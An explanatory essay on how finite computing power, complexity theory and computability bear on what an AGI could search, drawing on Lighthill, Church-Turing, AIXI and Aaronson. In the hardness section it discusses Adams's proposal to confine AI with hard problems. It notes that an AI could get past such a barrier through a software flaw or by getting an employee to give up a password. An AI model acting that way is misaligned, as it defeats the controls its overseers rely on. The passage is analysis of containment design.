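# Finite computing power and what an artificial general intelligence could search

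## What it means for a machine to search an enormous space

Many tasks that call for intelligence are searches. An airline planner looks for a good timetable among all those the airline could fly, an engineer looks for a workable layout among all the ways to place the parts, and a mathematician looks for a proof among all the strings of symbols that might be one. Computer scientists call the full set of candidates a problem's search space. Some search spaces are so large that no physical computer could check every candidate, and several writers have taken this as a limit on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do.

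At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. The argument from large search spaces covers both, because nothing in it depends on how clever the machine is:

1. Every machine that anyone could build, classical or quantum, has finite computing power.
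2. In many problems the number of candidate solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
3. So in many problems of quite ordinary size, the candidates outnumber the operations the machine can perform.
4. Therefore an AGI cannot search the spaces of those problems.

Few people dispute step 1. Genewein and colleagues list physical reasons for it, including the speed of light, which limits how fast signals travel, and the minimum energy needed to erase information. Quantum computers are faster on certain problems, but they also perform a finite number of operations. The World Economic Forum's *A computer scientist explains why AI has its limits* (2023) could suggest otherwise, since its summary promises computation "beyond the algorithms of a Turing machine" (the standard mathematical model of step-by-step computation, with unlimited memory and time).

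### How fast the candidates multiply

A plan made of n yes/no choices has 2^n possible versions, so 300 choices give about 2 × 10^90 candidates. A machine that checked a billion billion candidates every second would need around 6 × 10^64 years to check them all, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

Better hardware barely helps, because each extra choice doubles the work. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would be ten billion times greater after another decade. If all of that increase went into listing candidates, the search could cover 33 more choices.

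The number of possible routes grows even faster for a delivery driver who must visit n cities once each and return home. The starting city makes no difference to a round trip, so the driver can visit the other n−1 cities in (n−1)! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to n−1). This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n−1)!/2 different tours. The table compares this with 2^n and, for contrast, n^3.

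| Size n | n^3 | Yes/no plans, 2^n | Round trips, (n−1)!/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 181,440 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | 6 × 10^16 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^62 |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^155 |
| 300 | 27 million | 2 × 10^90 | 5 × 10^611 |

If a player has b moves to choose from at each turn and the game lasts d turns, the tree of possible games has b^d leaves. For chess, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, take b as about 35 and d as about 80, which gives roughly 10^123. They also consider alpha-beta pruning, a standard method that skips lines of play once it is clear that they cannot change the result. At best, it halves the exponent and leaves about 10^61 positions, which is still far too many to search.

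### The combinatorial explosion as a charge against AI

This growth is called *combinatorial explosion*, and critics held it against artificial intelligence more than fifty years ago. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, to assess the field, and he spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) found disappointment nearly everywhere and singled out one general cause, which was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to group the items in it grows explosively. Lighthill wrote that in automated theorem proving, the explosion had rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. The report badly damaged AI's standing in British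 universities and with its main funder for almost a decade.

Lighthill was right about the mathematics, but his practical judgments have held up less well. He thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, because of the combinatorial explosion. Ordinary phones now recognise both handwriting and speech with a large vocabulary. There are no fewer possible sentences than in 1973, so it must be a mistake to conclude that a task is beyond a machine just because it involves too many combinations.

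Lighthill granted that programs did well when their designers had put in a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem, and he called such programs heuristic. He counted this against AI, since the knowledge came from people. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that by a heuristic they usually meant a device for reducing it. Unlike Lighthill's usage, this definition doesn't require the shortcut to come from a person.

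### Three conclusions that people run together

Step 4 of the argument contains the word "search", and a good deal depends on what it means. Someone who accepts the argument might conclude any of the following:

- The machine cannot list every candidate.
- The machine cannot guarantee the best candidate on every instance (an instance is one particular case of a problem, such as one map of cities).
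- The machine cannot find a very good candidate on the instances that matter.

It follows from steps 1 to 3 that no machine can list every candidate, and nobody seriously disputes this. The other two statements need further support. Chess shows how much these statements differ. No computer has gone through the tree of possible games or can prove that its opening move is the best one, yet chess programs now beat every human player. Genewein and colleagues argue that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in practically every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently.

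A machine can sometimes be certain of finding the right answer without checking every possibility. For example, 100 different names have about 9 × 10^157 possible orderings, more than the chess tree has leaves, and only one is alphabetical. A laptop can find it with certainty by comparing two names at a time, in fewer than 600 comparisons. The size of a search space therefore does not determine whether a problem is hard. That depends on how much computation the best method needs, which computational complexity theory studies.

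### Easy and hard problems

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that leads to a correct answer on every instance of a problem. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. It is exponential if the number of steps multiplies by a constant factor each time n goes up by one, as 2^n does.

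These labels describe what happens as n increases without end, so strictly speaking they don't apply to a problem of bounded size, which a large enough table of answers could solve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes in a footnote that Turing machines, too, compute nothing in finite settings that a look-up table does not, yet computer scientists still find the concept immensely useful. Growth rates are likewise useful as a guide to large instances, though they are a poor guide to any single case.

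The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. By convention, complexity theorists equate P with what computers can feasibly solve (Dean and Naibo, 2024, *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*). The class NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone knows a quick way to find one.

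The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance consists of variables that can be true or false, together with a list of conditions that each mention at most three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions at once. Here is a small instance with five variables, a to e:

- a is true, or b is true, or c is true;
- a is false, or b is false, or d is true;
- a is false, or d is false, or e is true;
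- c is false, or d is false, or e is false.

Five variables allow 2^5 = 32 candidates, and 16 of them meet all four conditions. Anyone can check a candidate by reading down the list, but it is possible to find a solution without trying all 32. Suppose a and b are both true. The second condition then forces d to be true, the third forces e to be true, and the fourth forces c to be false. These steps identify the only solution among the eight candidates in which a and b are true. Computer scientists use the term "structure of an instance" for regularities like these, which let an algorithm rule out many candidates without checking each one.

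With 300 variables, checking a proposed assignment is still quick, but the search space has grown to 2 × 10^90. Chains of forced moves can sometimes cut this space down, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that manages this for every formula. Every problem in NP translates efficiently into 3-SAT, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for all of NP. Problems with this property are called NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, and finding the shortest delivery tour is another of them. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm for such problems exists, but as Dean and Naibo note, nobody has proved that P and NP are different.

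Some other problems have been proved to be hard. Dean and Naibo describe a theorem that Michael Rabin used in 1974 to strengthen Lighthill's complaint. It concerns Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. Algorithms exist that decide every statement in this theory, but Rabin and Fischer proved that for any such algorithm and every large enough n, some statements of length n take more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a constant above zero. The proof assumes nothing about P and NP. No machine can guarantee an answer to every statement of moderate length in reasonable time, however carefully it or its designers have thought about the problem.

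### Worst cases and good solutions

All these results concern the worst case, meaning the amount of computation an algorithm needs on the hardest instance of a given size. They don't establish how common hard instances are. Sometimes a small restriction eliminates them. For example, the satisfiability problem is in P if each condition mentions at most two variables.

Machine learning illustrates the difference. A tiny neural network might have two hidden units and one output, all of them simple on/off thresholds. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether any setting of such a network's weights classifies a given set of labelled examples correctly. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out that this does not make every practical training problem hard. Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights, and they only need weights that work well, whereas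 the theorem concerns a perfect fit.

A search that doesn't need the exact best solution can use a heuristic or an approximation algorithm. A heuristic is a rule that often finds good solutions quickly but has no guarantee of doing so for every instance. An approximation algorithm has a guarantee, but a weaker one than finding the best solution. On an ordinary flat map, for example, a known method always produces a delivery tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. Neither approach works for every problem. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) accepts that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that AI relies on heuristics, and he expects machines to surpass human intelligence. But he maintains that heuristics also have fundamental limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems approximately. Genewein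 and colleagues agree that complexity limits apply to advanced AI, but stress that approximate solutions often perform well in practice with far less computation than the worst-case bound.

Both statements can be true, since Walsh is talking about some classes of problems and Genewein and colleagues about what often happens. Which problems matter, and how many of them resemble the worst case, is an empirical question. Recent work in mathematics provides some evidence. Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computational system, but granted that their argument would be less relevant if the cases people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. At the time, they knew of no high-profile open question that a computer could reasonably be credited with settling. Two years later, Genewein and colleagues could cite OpenAI's reports of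 a machine-made proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, and of hundreds of further mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. Mathematicians will need time to assess these reports, and Rabin's theorem still holds regardless. But the reports suggest that the worst case is a poor guide to the questions mathematicians actually ask.

### Where opinions divide

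People who have thought about finite computing power and AGI tend towards one of three views:

- The Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a definite procedure can compute, already sets the limit on what an AGI could search.
- The limit that counts is the hardness of search problems, which binds every intelligence however advanced and will keep many problems of planning, design and proof out of its reach.
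- The limits are real, but they mostly concern complete lists and guarantees, and they leave room for machines that search far better than any human.

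## The view that the Church-Turing thesis sets the limit

The Church-Turing thesis is a claim about which problems a definite procedure can solve at all. It limits machines in a different way from finite computing power, and it has no bearing on whether a machine could search every chess game or every delivery tour. People sometimes mistakenly cite it as the reason an AGI could not search an enormous space, partly because the name now covers several claims.

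### Three theses under one name

In 1936 a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wanted to know what such a person could work out by following fixed rules, without any ingenuity. Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. The original thesis is that this machine can compute everything a person could compute by rule, given unlimited time and paper. Church made an equivalent proposal in his own notation.

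Copeland and Shagrir (2018), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, review the evidence for the thesis. Nobody has found a counterexample, and four definitions of computability that logicians proposed independently in 1936 all cover the same functions. Turing also argued directly from how a clerk computes. A clerk can take in only so many symbols at once, changes one symbol at a time and has a finite number of states of mind, so a Turing machine can copy the clerk's work step by step. Turing thought such arguments rest on intuition and fall short of mathematical proof. Copeland and Shagrir agree, but they find the evidence more than sufficient.

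A machine need not share a clerk's limits, so the argument doesn't automatically carry over to machines. In 1980 Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, extended it to machines with many parts working at the same time, provided that there is a lower limit on the size of the parts and an upper limit on the speed of the signals. In 1985 Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch separately proposed that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch wanted the simulation to be perfect. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantities that vary continuously, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Such proposals are called the physical Church-Turing thesis. Its modest form is that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot.

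Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues briefly for this view. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical system. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. So an ordinary computer can eventually reproduce whatever a physical system can compute. Fox concludes that an intelligent machine might solve problems with less computation but could not go beyond what Turing machines compute. The argument depends on current physics, which has no settled theory of quantum gravity. Copeland and Shagrir are more cautious. They know of no evidence that even the strongest physical version of the thesis is false, but they think it premature to call it true.

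The extended Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. If this is true, complexity theorists can study which problems are easy or hard without worrying about hardware. The evidence is that conventional computer designs, however different, can all simulate one another with at most this much slowdown.

Quantum computing is the main challenge to the extended thesis. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors whole numbers into primes in polynomial time, far faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers have no fast method, so the algorithm doesn't quite refute the thesis. Copeland and Shagrir add that some computer scientists doubt whether the quantum computer in Shor's algorithm is a physically reasonable machine. Even if the extended thesis is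 false, the original and physical theses can still be true, since a Turing machine can factor any number given enough time.

### Why the thesis does not make computing power finite

None of these theses limits the number of steps a machine can take. Computability theory leaves out such limits by design. According to *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), one could equally define a computable function as one that a Python or C program can compute given unlimited time and memory.

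Suppose someone hopes to show, from the thesis alone, that no machine can search all the plans with 300 yes/no choices. The attempt fails for the following reason:

1. The search space is finite, with 2^300 plans.
2. Some definite procedure gives each plan a score.
3. A Turing machine can therefore write down a plan, compute its score, keep the plan if it beats the best so far, and move on to the next.
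4. After 2^300 rounds, the machine has checked every plan, and it stops with the best one on its tape.

No real machine could finish the search, but a Turing machine has no time limit, so the problem is computable, as is every other problem with a finite search space and a computable score. Examples include finding the shortest delivery tour and deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution. Perfect chess is also computable, because the rules force every game to end, which makes the tree of possible games finite. Even Presburger arithmetic, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, has an algorithm that decides whether any given statement is true.

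Computing power is finite because a real computer has limited matter, energy and time, and a region of space can hold only so much information. These physical limits are logically independent of the Church-Turing thesis. In a universe with endless energy and time, the thesis could still be true, and a machine could search any finite space completely. If a device solved a problem that no Turing machine can solve and then wore out after ten uses, the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false, but the device's computing power would still be finite.

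People who defend the physical Church-Turing thesis often assume finiteness. Wolfram, for example, expected the thesis to hold if physical systems store information at a finite density and transmit it at a finite rate. Deriving finite computing power from the thesis would then be circular.

### What the thesis does exclude

Some problems are ones that no algorithm can solve, however long it runs. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If the program does stop, running it for long enough will show this. If it is still going after a trillion steps, it might stop at the next step or never. Running the program amounts to searching the whole numbers for the step at which it stops, and the search never ends if there is no such step.

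Turing's 1936 work contains the essential idea of the proof, which textbooks now usually give like this:

1. Suppose that a program H correctly answers, for every program and every input, whether the program halts.
2. Use H to build a program D. Given the text of any program p, D first runs H to check whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H's answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is no, D stops.
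3. Run D on its own text. If H's answer is that D halts, D loops for ever, and if H's answer is that D never halts, D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

This is a theorem about Turing machines. The Church-Turing thesis extends it to every definite procedure, and the physical thesis extends it to every machine anyone could build, including an AGI. However, the theorem allows a program that answers correctly in many cases and gives up on the rest. Programmers already use such tools, and an AGI could presumably write much better ones.

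The same difficulty affects many other questions about programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which modifies a program with the property so that it first runs some other program to the end. Whether the combined program has the property then depends on whether the other program halts. Fox warns against stretching this result, because he finds that it cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being intelligent or moral.

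An example from physics shows that undecidability can depend on the search having no limit. Some materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next one up, which affects how they behave. As Copeland and Shagrir report, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide, from a description of how neighbouring atoms interact, whether an endless sheet of those atoms has such a gap. They built the halting problem into the interactions and admitted that their model is highly artificial. For any finite sheet, however, a Turing machine can calculate the energy levels to any desired accuracy.

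A machine can list all the proofs in a formal system, so it will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever. But whether the statement has a proof under a thousand pages is computable, because the search space is finite.

A search can fail even with a finite list of candidates if the score is not computable. One example is the search for the shortest program that prints a given file. A program that contains the file and prints it is one solution, so only the finitely many shorter programs need checking. But some of these run forever without printing anything, and no algorithm can identify them in every case.

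No program can compute the length of the shortest program for every file, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose such a program existed. A new program could use it to go through all possible files in order and print the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. This new program might need only a few thousand bits, so the file it prints would have a program much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

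### An ideal agent and its computable relative

The same difficulty appears in a well-known theory of ideal intelligence. Marcus Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes an agent that later work calls AIXI. The agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it produces an output, and its environment returns an input that includes a reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible in an environment about which it has no information at the start. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

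1. Take every program that could be generating the environment, and discard those that would have produced different inputs so far.
2. Give each remaining program of length l bits the weight 2^(−l), so that one extra bit halves the weight. Simple explanations therefore count for more than complicated ones.
3. For each possible action, calculate the total reward to expect under these weights over a set number of future cycles, if all later actions are also the best available. Take the action with the highest total.

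Hutter argues that this is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but acknowledges that it is uncomputable. There are infinitely many programs to weigh, and no algorithm can tell in every case which of them will ever produce another input.

Hutter therefore adds a version with limits, now called AIXItl. It uses only programs of at most l bits and runs each one for at most t steps per cycle. There are about 2^l such programs, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. The difficult part is choosing which program to follow. Each program must estimate its own future reward, and AIXItl considers only programs that it has proved never overestimate it. Among those, it follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter claims that the result is effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

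A Turing machine can run AIXItl, so computability theory doesn't rule it out. But AIXItl searches exhaustively through possible minds, and finite computing power makes that search infeasible for every interesting value of l. With l = 300 bits, only about 37 characters of text, it has to run some 2 × 10^90 programs in each cycle. Present-day AI models take up many billions of bits.

This doesn't imply that an AGI is impossible. People function well despite falling far short of AIXI, and an AGI only has to match the median human on most tasks.

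### The claim that no algorithm can be an AGI

Mappouras and Rossides (2025) use computability theory much more boldly in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, claiming to have proved that no algorithm can be an AGI. If so, the size of the computing budget would be irrelevant. By AGI they mean the ability to be creative and innovate in a field in a way that unlocks previously unknown functional capabilities. Most people never do this, so the definition demands far more than the median human's performance. Their theorem is that an algorithm cannot demonstrate a functional capability it did not have at the start. It can only use, combine or rearrange the capabilities it already has.

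Their argument is an induction over Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. It starts with the simplest circuits and builds up to larger ones. To prove the theorem, it has to show that a larger circuit never has a capability that its parts lacked.

Whether this is true depends on what counts as new. A NAND gate takes two inputs and outputs false only when both are true. One gate cannot add numbers, but *Computons for Control-Driven Boolean Circuits* (2026) explains that NAND gates are enough to build any Boolean function on inputs of a fixed length. Nine of them can add three binary digits, and bigger networks can multiply or play chess. So in the ordinary sense of "new", circuits constantly gain new capabilities that their parts lack.

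Mappouras and Rossides could answer that addition is a combination of existing capabilities, which they allow. This saves the theorem but leaves it with very little content. Any computer's output is then a combination of what NAND gates do, so nothing a computer produced could count as new, not even a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The same standard would disqualify every proof and design that humans have written down, because all of them are arrangements of symbols that already existed.

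The step from circuits to algorithms also needs some care. *Position* (2026), a paper on the computing power of language models, points out that a single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, whereas a Turing machine accepts any length. This difference matters little, because one large circuit can reproduce whatever a real computer does in a limited time.

A more damaging reply is that, if the workings of a brain are computable, the theorem implies that no human being has ever been creative in the required sense. Some algorithm would do everything the brain does, and the theorem would apply to that algorithm. Anyone who accepts the theorem and also thinks that people have made real discoveries must therefore believe that brains do something no Turing machine can do. That means rejecting the physical Church-Turing thesis, and an argument about logic gates provides no evidence against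 that thesis.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also hold that AGI is impossible, and they reject the appeal to brains. In their account of that argument, the brain is a finite physical system governed by physical laws, and a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system. They object that this last claim is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the equations and exact starting state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody could obtain. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

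None of this saves the theorem of Mappouras and Rossides, which covers all algorithms, including those that nobody will ever find. One computable brain would therefore refute it, even if nobody could measure that brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that scientists cannot obtain adequate models of complex systems such as the human mind, and say they do not claim that the dynamics are uncomputable once known. But engineers may not need such a model to build an AGI. They train systems on data and keep what works, and evolution produced brains without any model. Landgrebe and Smith reply that past data cannot prepare a system for a world whose patterns keep changing. How far that is true is an empirical question that computability theory cannot answer.

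The philosopher J. R. Lucas made an older argument of this type in 1961, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He argued that for any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, there is a true statement that the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true. The usual reply is that the person has to assume that the machine is consistent, and people have no general way to check this. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) make such an assumption explicit. They prove, in the style of Gödel and Turing, that a system that is always accurate, and that people trust to be so, cannot match human reasoning on every problem. The result does not apply to a system that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do.

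### Proposals for machines beyond Turing

Anyone who believes that brains outdo Turing machines needs a physical process that could make this possible. The physicist Roger Penrose suggested that a future theory of quantum gravity might describe one. Gandy (1993), in *On the impossibility of using analogue machines to calculate non-computable functions*, replied that such a theory would need non-computability built into it.

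Other proposals rely on infinite precision. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann showed that an idealised neural network could compute more than a Turing machine if its weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits. The digits of such a weight could encode the answers to every halting question, and the network would only have to read them off. One objection is that a finite region of space holds a finite amount of information, so no physical weight has infinitely many meaningful digits. In practice, random noise would swamp all but the first few. Someone would also need to have the answers already in order to set the weight correctly.

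Gandy's objection applies to analogue machines in general, which compute with continuously varying quantities such as electric currents. One of his examples uses a circuit that responds to the rate of change of a current. The designer chooses the current so that its rate of change at a certain moment is positive if the answer to a halting-type question is yes, and exactly zero if it is no. But if an ordinary computer would need n steps to confirm a yes, the signal for yes lasts less than 2^(−n) units of time, and the engineer must control the current with similar accuracy.

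To build a machine that answers the first J questions correctly, the engineer therefore needs an upper limit on n for all of them. This limit grows faster than any computable function of J. An engineer who knew it would not need the analogue machine, because an ordinary computer could run for that many steps and then answer no to every question still unanswered. Amplifying the signal doesn't help, since the engineer would need the same limit to know how much to amplify it. Gandy offered this argument as a challenge to anyone with a counterexample, and did not think it could be proved without a narrow definition of "analogue machine".

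Quantum computers also cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) give two physical reasons in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*: a finite space can store only limited information, and a measurement reveals only part of what a quantum state contains.

The most elaborate proposal uses general relativity. Some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, allow one observer to receive signals from the entire endless future of another object within a finite time. Copeland and Shagrir describe a version by István Németi and colleagues. A computer on Earth runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts, while a traveller falls into a slowly rotating black hole. During the fall, the clock on Earth runs faster and faster relative to the traveller's, without limit, so even an endless run of the program takes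 a finite amount of the traveller's time. If no signal has arrived by the end of that time, the program never halts.

*Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* concludes that whether the physical Church-Turing thesis is true can depend on which theory of physics one assumes. Copeland and Shagrir call the idea that people might build such a machine "highly controversial", and there are several physical objections to it. The signals would arrive compressed into ever shorter times, so their energy would keep rising and could destroy the traveller. Physicists also suspect that the inner region of a real rotating black hole is too unstable to cross safely. And black holes should slowly evaporate, which would leave only a finite time for the computation outside.

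Another problem is that the computer on Earth would have to run forever, with an endless supply of energy and memory. With those resources, it could search any finite space exhaustively without the black hole.

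## The view that hard search problems bind every intelligence

Every real machine has limited time, so what it can search depends on how many steps the best method needs. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, so some computer scientists conclude that these problems will limit an AGI, and any superintelligence after it, as they limit people.

Walsh uses this as one of several arguments against a technological singularity, in which a machine redesigns itself, grows exponentially more intelligent and soon far surpasses people. He argues that even exponential growth in performance cannot overcome computational complexity. For example, if a machine has to check every possible plan, even tenfold growth in computing power every year lets it handle only about three more yes/no choices each year. Exhaustive search is harder still for delivery tours, because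 adding a city multiplies the number of tours by the number of cities already on the map. At 50 cities, each extra city takes 1.7 years of tenfold annual growth, and at 500 cities it takes 2.7 years.

This limits what the machine can solve, but it limits the growth of its intelligence only if becoming more intelligent requires solving ever larger problems of this kind. Walsh suggests something similar may happen, since the problems that must be solved to increase intelligence might get harder faster than the machines improve. But he doesn't show that these problems are NP-hard, and so far engineers have improved AI by finding designs better than the previous ones, without needing the best possible design. In 2016 Walsh predicted that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, and he doubted only that its growth would be runaway.

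### Hardness in place of "intelligence"

Keith Adams, a software engineer who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, wants hardness to replace intelligence as the central idea in debates about advanced AI. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) points out that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate bounds on what it can do, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness does have one, and a problem's hardness doesn't depend on the details of the machine, as long as the machine follows the principles of computers that people know how to design. Hardness is also a property of the problem itself, so a proof of hardness covers every algorithm that any mind could invent.

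Adams proposes that engineers who want to confine an AI should build the barriers out of hard problems. Cryptographers already work this way, since an attacker without the key must solve a hard problem to read the message. Adams also expects hard problems to occur so often in ordinary life that they will confine a superintelligence even if nobody builds such barriers.

Adams is right that a proof of hardness applies no matter how clever the solver is. But the same limits apply to people, who have still built hydrogen bombs and cured diseases. An AI could be far more capable than any human even if both remained far from the best possible solutions. Another weakness is in the comparison with cryptography, because a cryptographer chooses the puzzle, whereas an AI that wants to get past a barrier can look for an easier problem, such as a mistake in the software or an employee who will give away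 a password. Adams doesn't claim that cryptography and AI safety correspond exactly. He mainly demands that anyone who proposes extreme measures against AI have an argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

### How one fast method would solve every problem in NP

Adams gives three examples of hard problems: finding the shortest delivery tour, satisfying a logical formula, and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can hold. The yes/no versions of these problems, such as whether any tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, are NP-complete, which means that they are NP-hard and belong to NP. A fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, because a quick procedure called a reduction can turn each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer.

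For example, 3-SAT reduces to a problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of the pairs, and a clique is a group of points in which every pair has a line. The reduction works like this:

1. For each condition in the 3-SAT instance, draw one point for each way of meeting it. The condition "a is true, or b is true, or c is true" gives three points.
2. Draw a line between two points if they come from different conditions and don't contradict each other. The points "a is true" and "a is false" get no line.
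3. Ask whether the graph has a clique with as many points as there are conditions.

Such a clique contains one point from each condition, and its points never contradict each other, so they describe a solution. Conversely, every solution gives such a clique. The four-condition instance from the first section becomes a graph with 12 points. One of its cliques contains "b is true" from the first condition, "a is false" from the second and third, and "d is false" from the fourth. Any assignment with these values meets all four conditions.

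Now suppose that someone found a fast method for cliques. To solve any other problem in NP, such as a timetable or a jigsaw puzzle, they could proceed as follows:

1. Take the program that checks proposed solutions, which must exist and be fast because the problem is in NP. Write it as a circuit of logic gates.
2. Give each wire in the circuit a true/false variable, and describe each gate by a few conditions. For an AND gate with inputs x and y and output z, the conditions are "z is false or x is true", "z is false or y is true", and "z is true or x is false or y is false".
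3. Add the condition that the circuit's final output is true. Some assignment meets all the conditions exactly when some proposed solution passes the check.
4. Turn these conditions into a graph and run the fast method for cliques.

Each stage takes polynomial time, and so does the whole procedure. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) counts this among the advantages of defining "efficient" as polynomial time, because an efficient program that calls another efficient program is still efficient.

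Finding mathematical proofs is another of these problems. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program could check every candidate, but with n = 1,000 it would still be running when the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation. Gödel saw that a method needing only about n or n^2 steps would let machines replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes/no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The problem is NP-complete, so asking whether it can be solved in polynomial time is equivalent to asking whether P equals NP.

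Reductions explain why people who hold this view expect hardness almost everywhere. A failure to find a fast method for one NP-complete problem is also evidence against a fast method for any of the others. But a reduction only shows that a problem has some hard instances. An airline's real timetables may look nothing like the ones produced by translating a difficult formula.

### Hardness as an assumption about the physical world

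Hardness as described so far is a property of mathematical models of computers. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed treating it as a principle of physics as well. His NP Hardness Assumption is that no physical means can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

Some people have hoped that nature already does so. According to a popular story, when two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped into soapy water, the soap film quickly settles into the shortest network of lines connecting the pegs. Finding that network is NP-hard. Aaronson tried the experiment with three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more it often didn't, and dipping the same pegs twice could produce two different networks. The film can get stuck in an arrangement that is better than similar ones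 but not the best, much as a rock can rest in a mountain crevice because it would have to roll uphill before it could roll further down.

One objection to the assumption is that growth rates don't strictly apply to problems of bounded size, which are the only ones anybody meets. Aaronson answers with a finite version of the assumption, that no physical procedure can decide in general whether a graph with 10^8 points has a clique of 10^7 points, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right, within 10^80 seconds as the person waiting experiences them. That is more than 10^62 times the age of the universe. Aaronson regards "exponential time" as shorthand for statements like this one, and admits that the shorthand could fail. For instance, if finding the largest clique in a graph with n points took 1.000000001^n steps, the growth would be exponential, but a graph with 10^8 points would take only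 about 1.1 steps.

The finite version is therefore a separate claim, which a proof that P differs from NP would not establish. It also concerns the worst case, as the words "in general" indicate. If a coin toss decides whether to draw a line between each pair of the 10^8 points, the largest clique will almost certainly have fewer than 50 points, so one can answer no without using a computer. The assumption is about graphs in which a large clique, or the lack of one, is much harder to detect.

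Another objection is that laws of physics forbid things outright, whereas the NP Hardness Assumption only predicts that something will take a very long time. Aaronson replies that the second law of thermodynamics also only predicts a long wait. The gas particles in a box will eventually all gather on one side, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of particles. He concedes that the second law rests on elementary statistics, while a purely mathematical discovery could refute the NP Hardness Assumption. He suggests dividing the assumption into a mathematical part, such as the conjecture that P and NP differ, and a physical part, the claim that no physical mechanism exponentially speeds up a search that can only test candidates.

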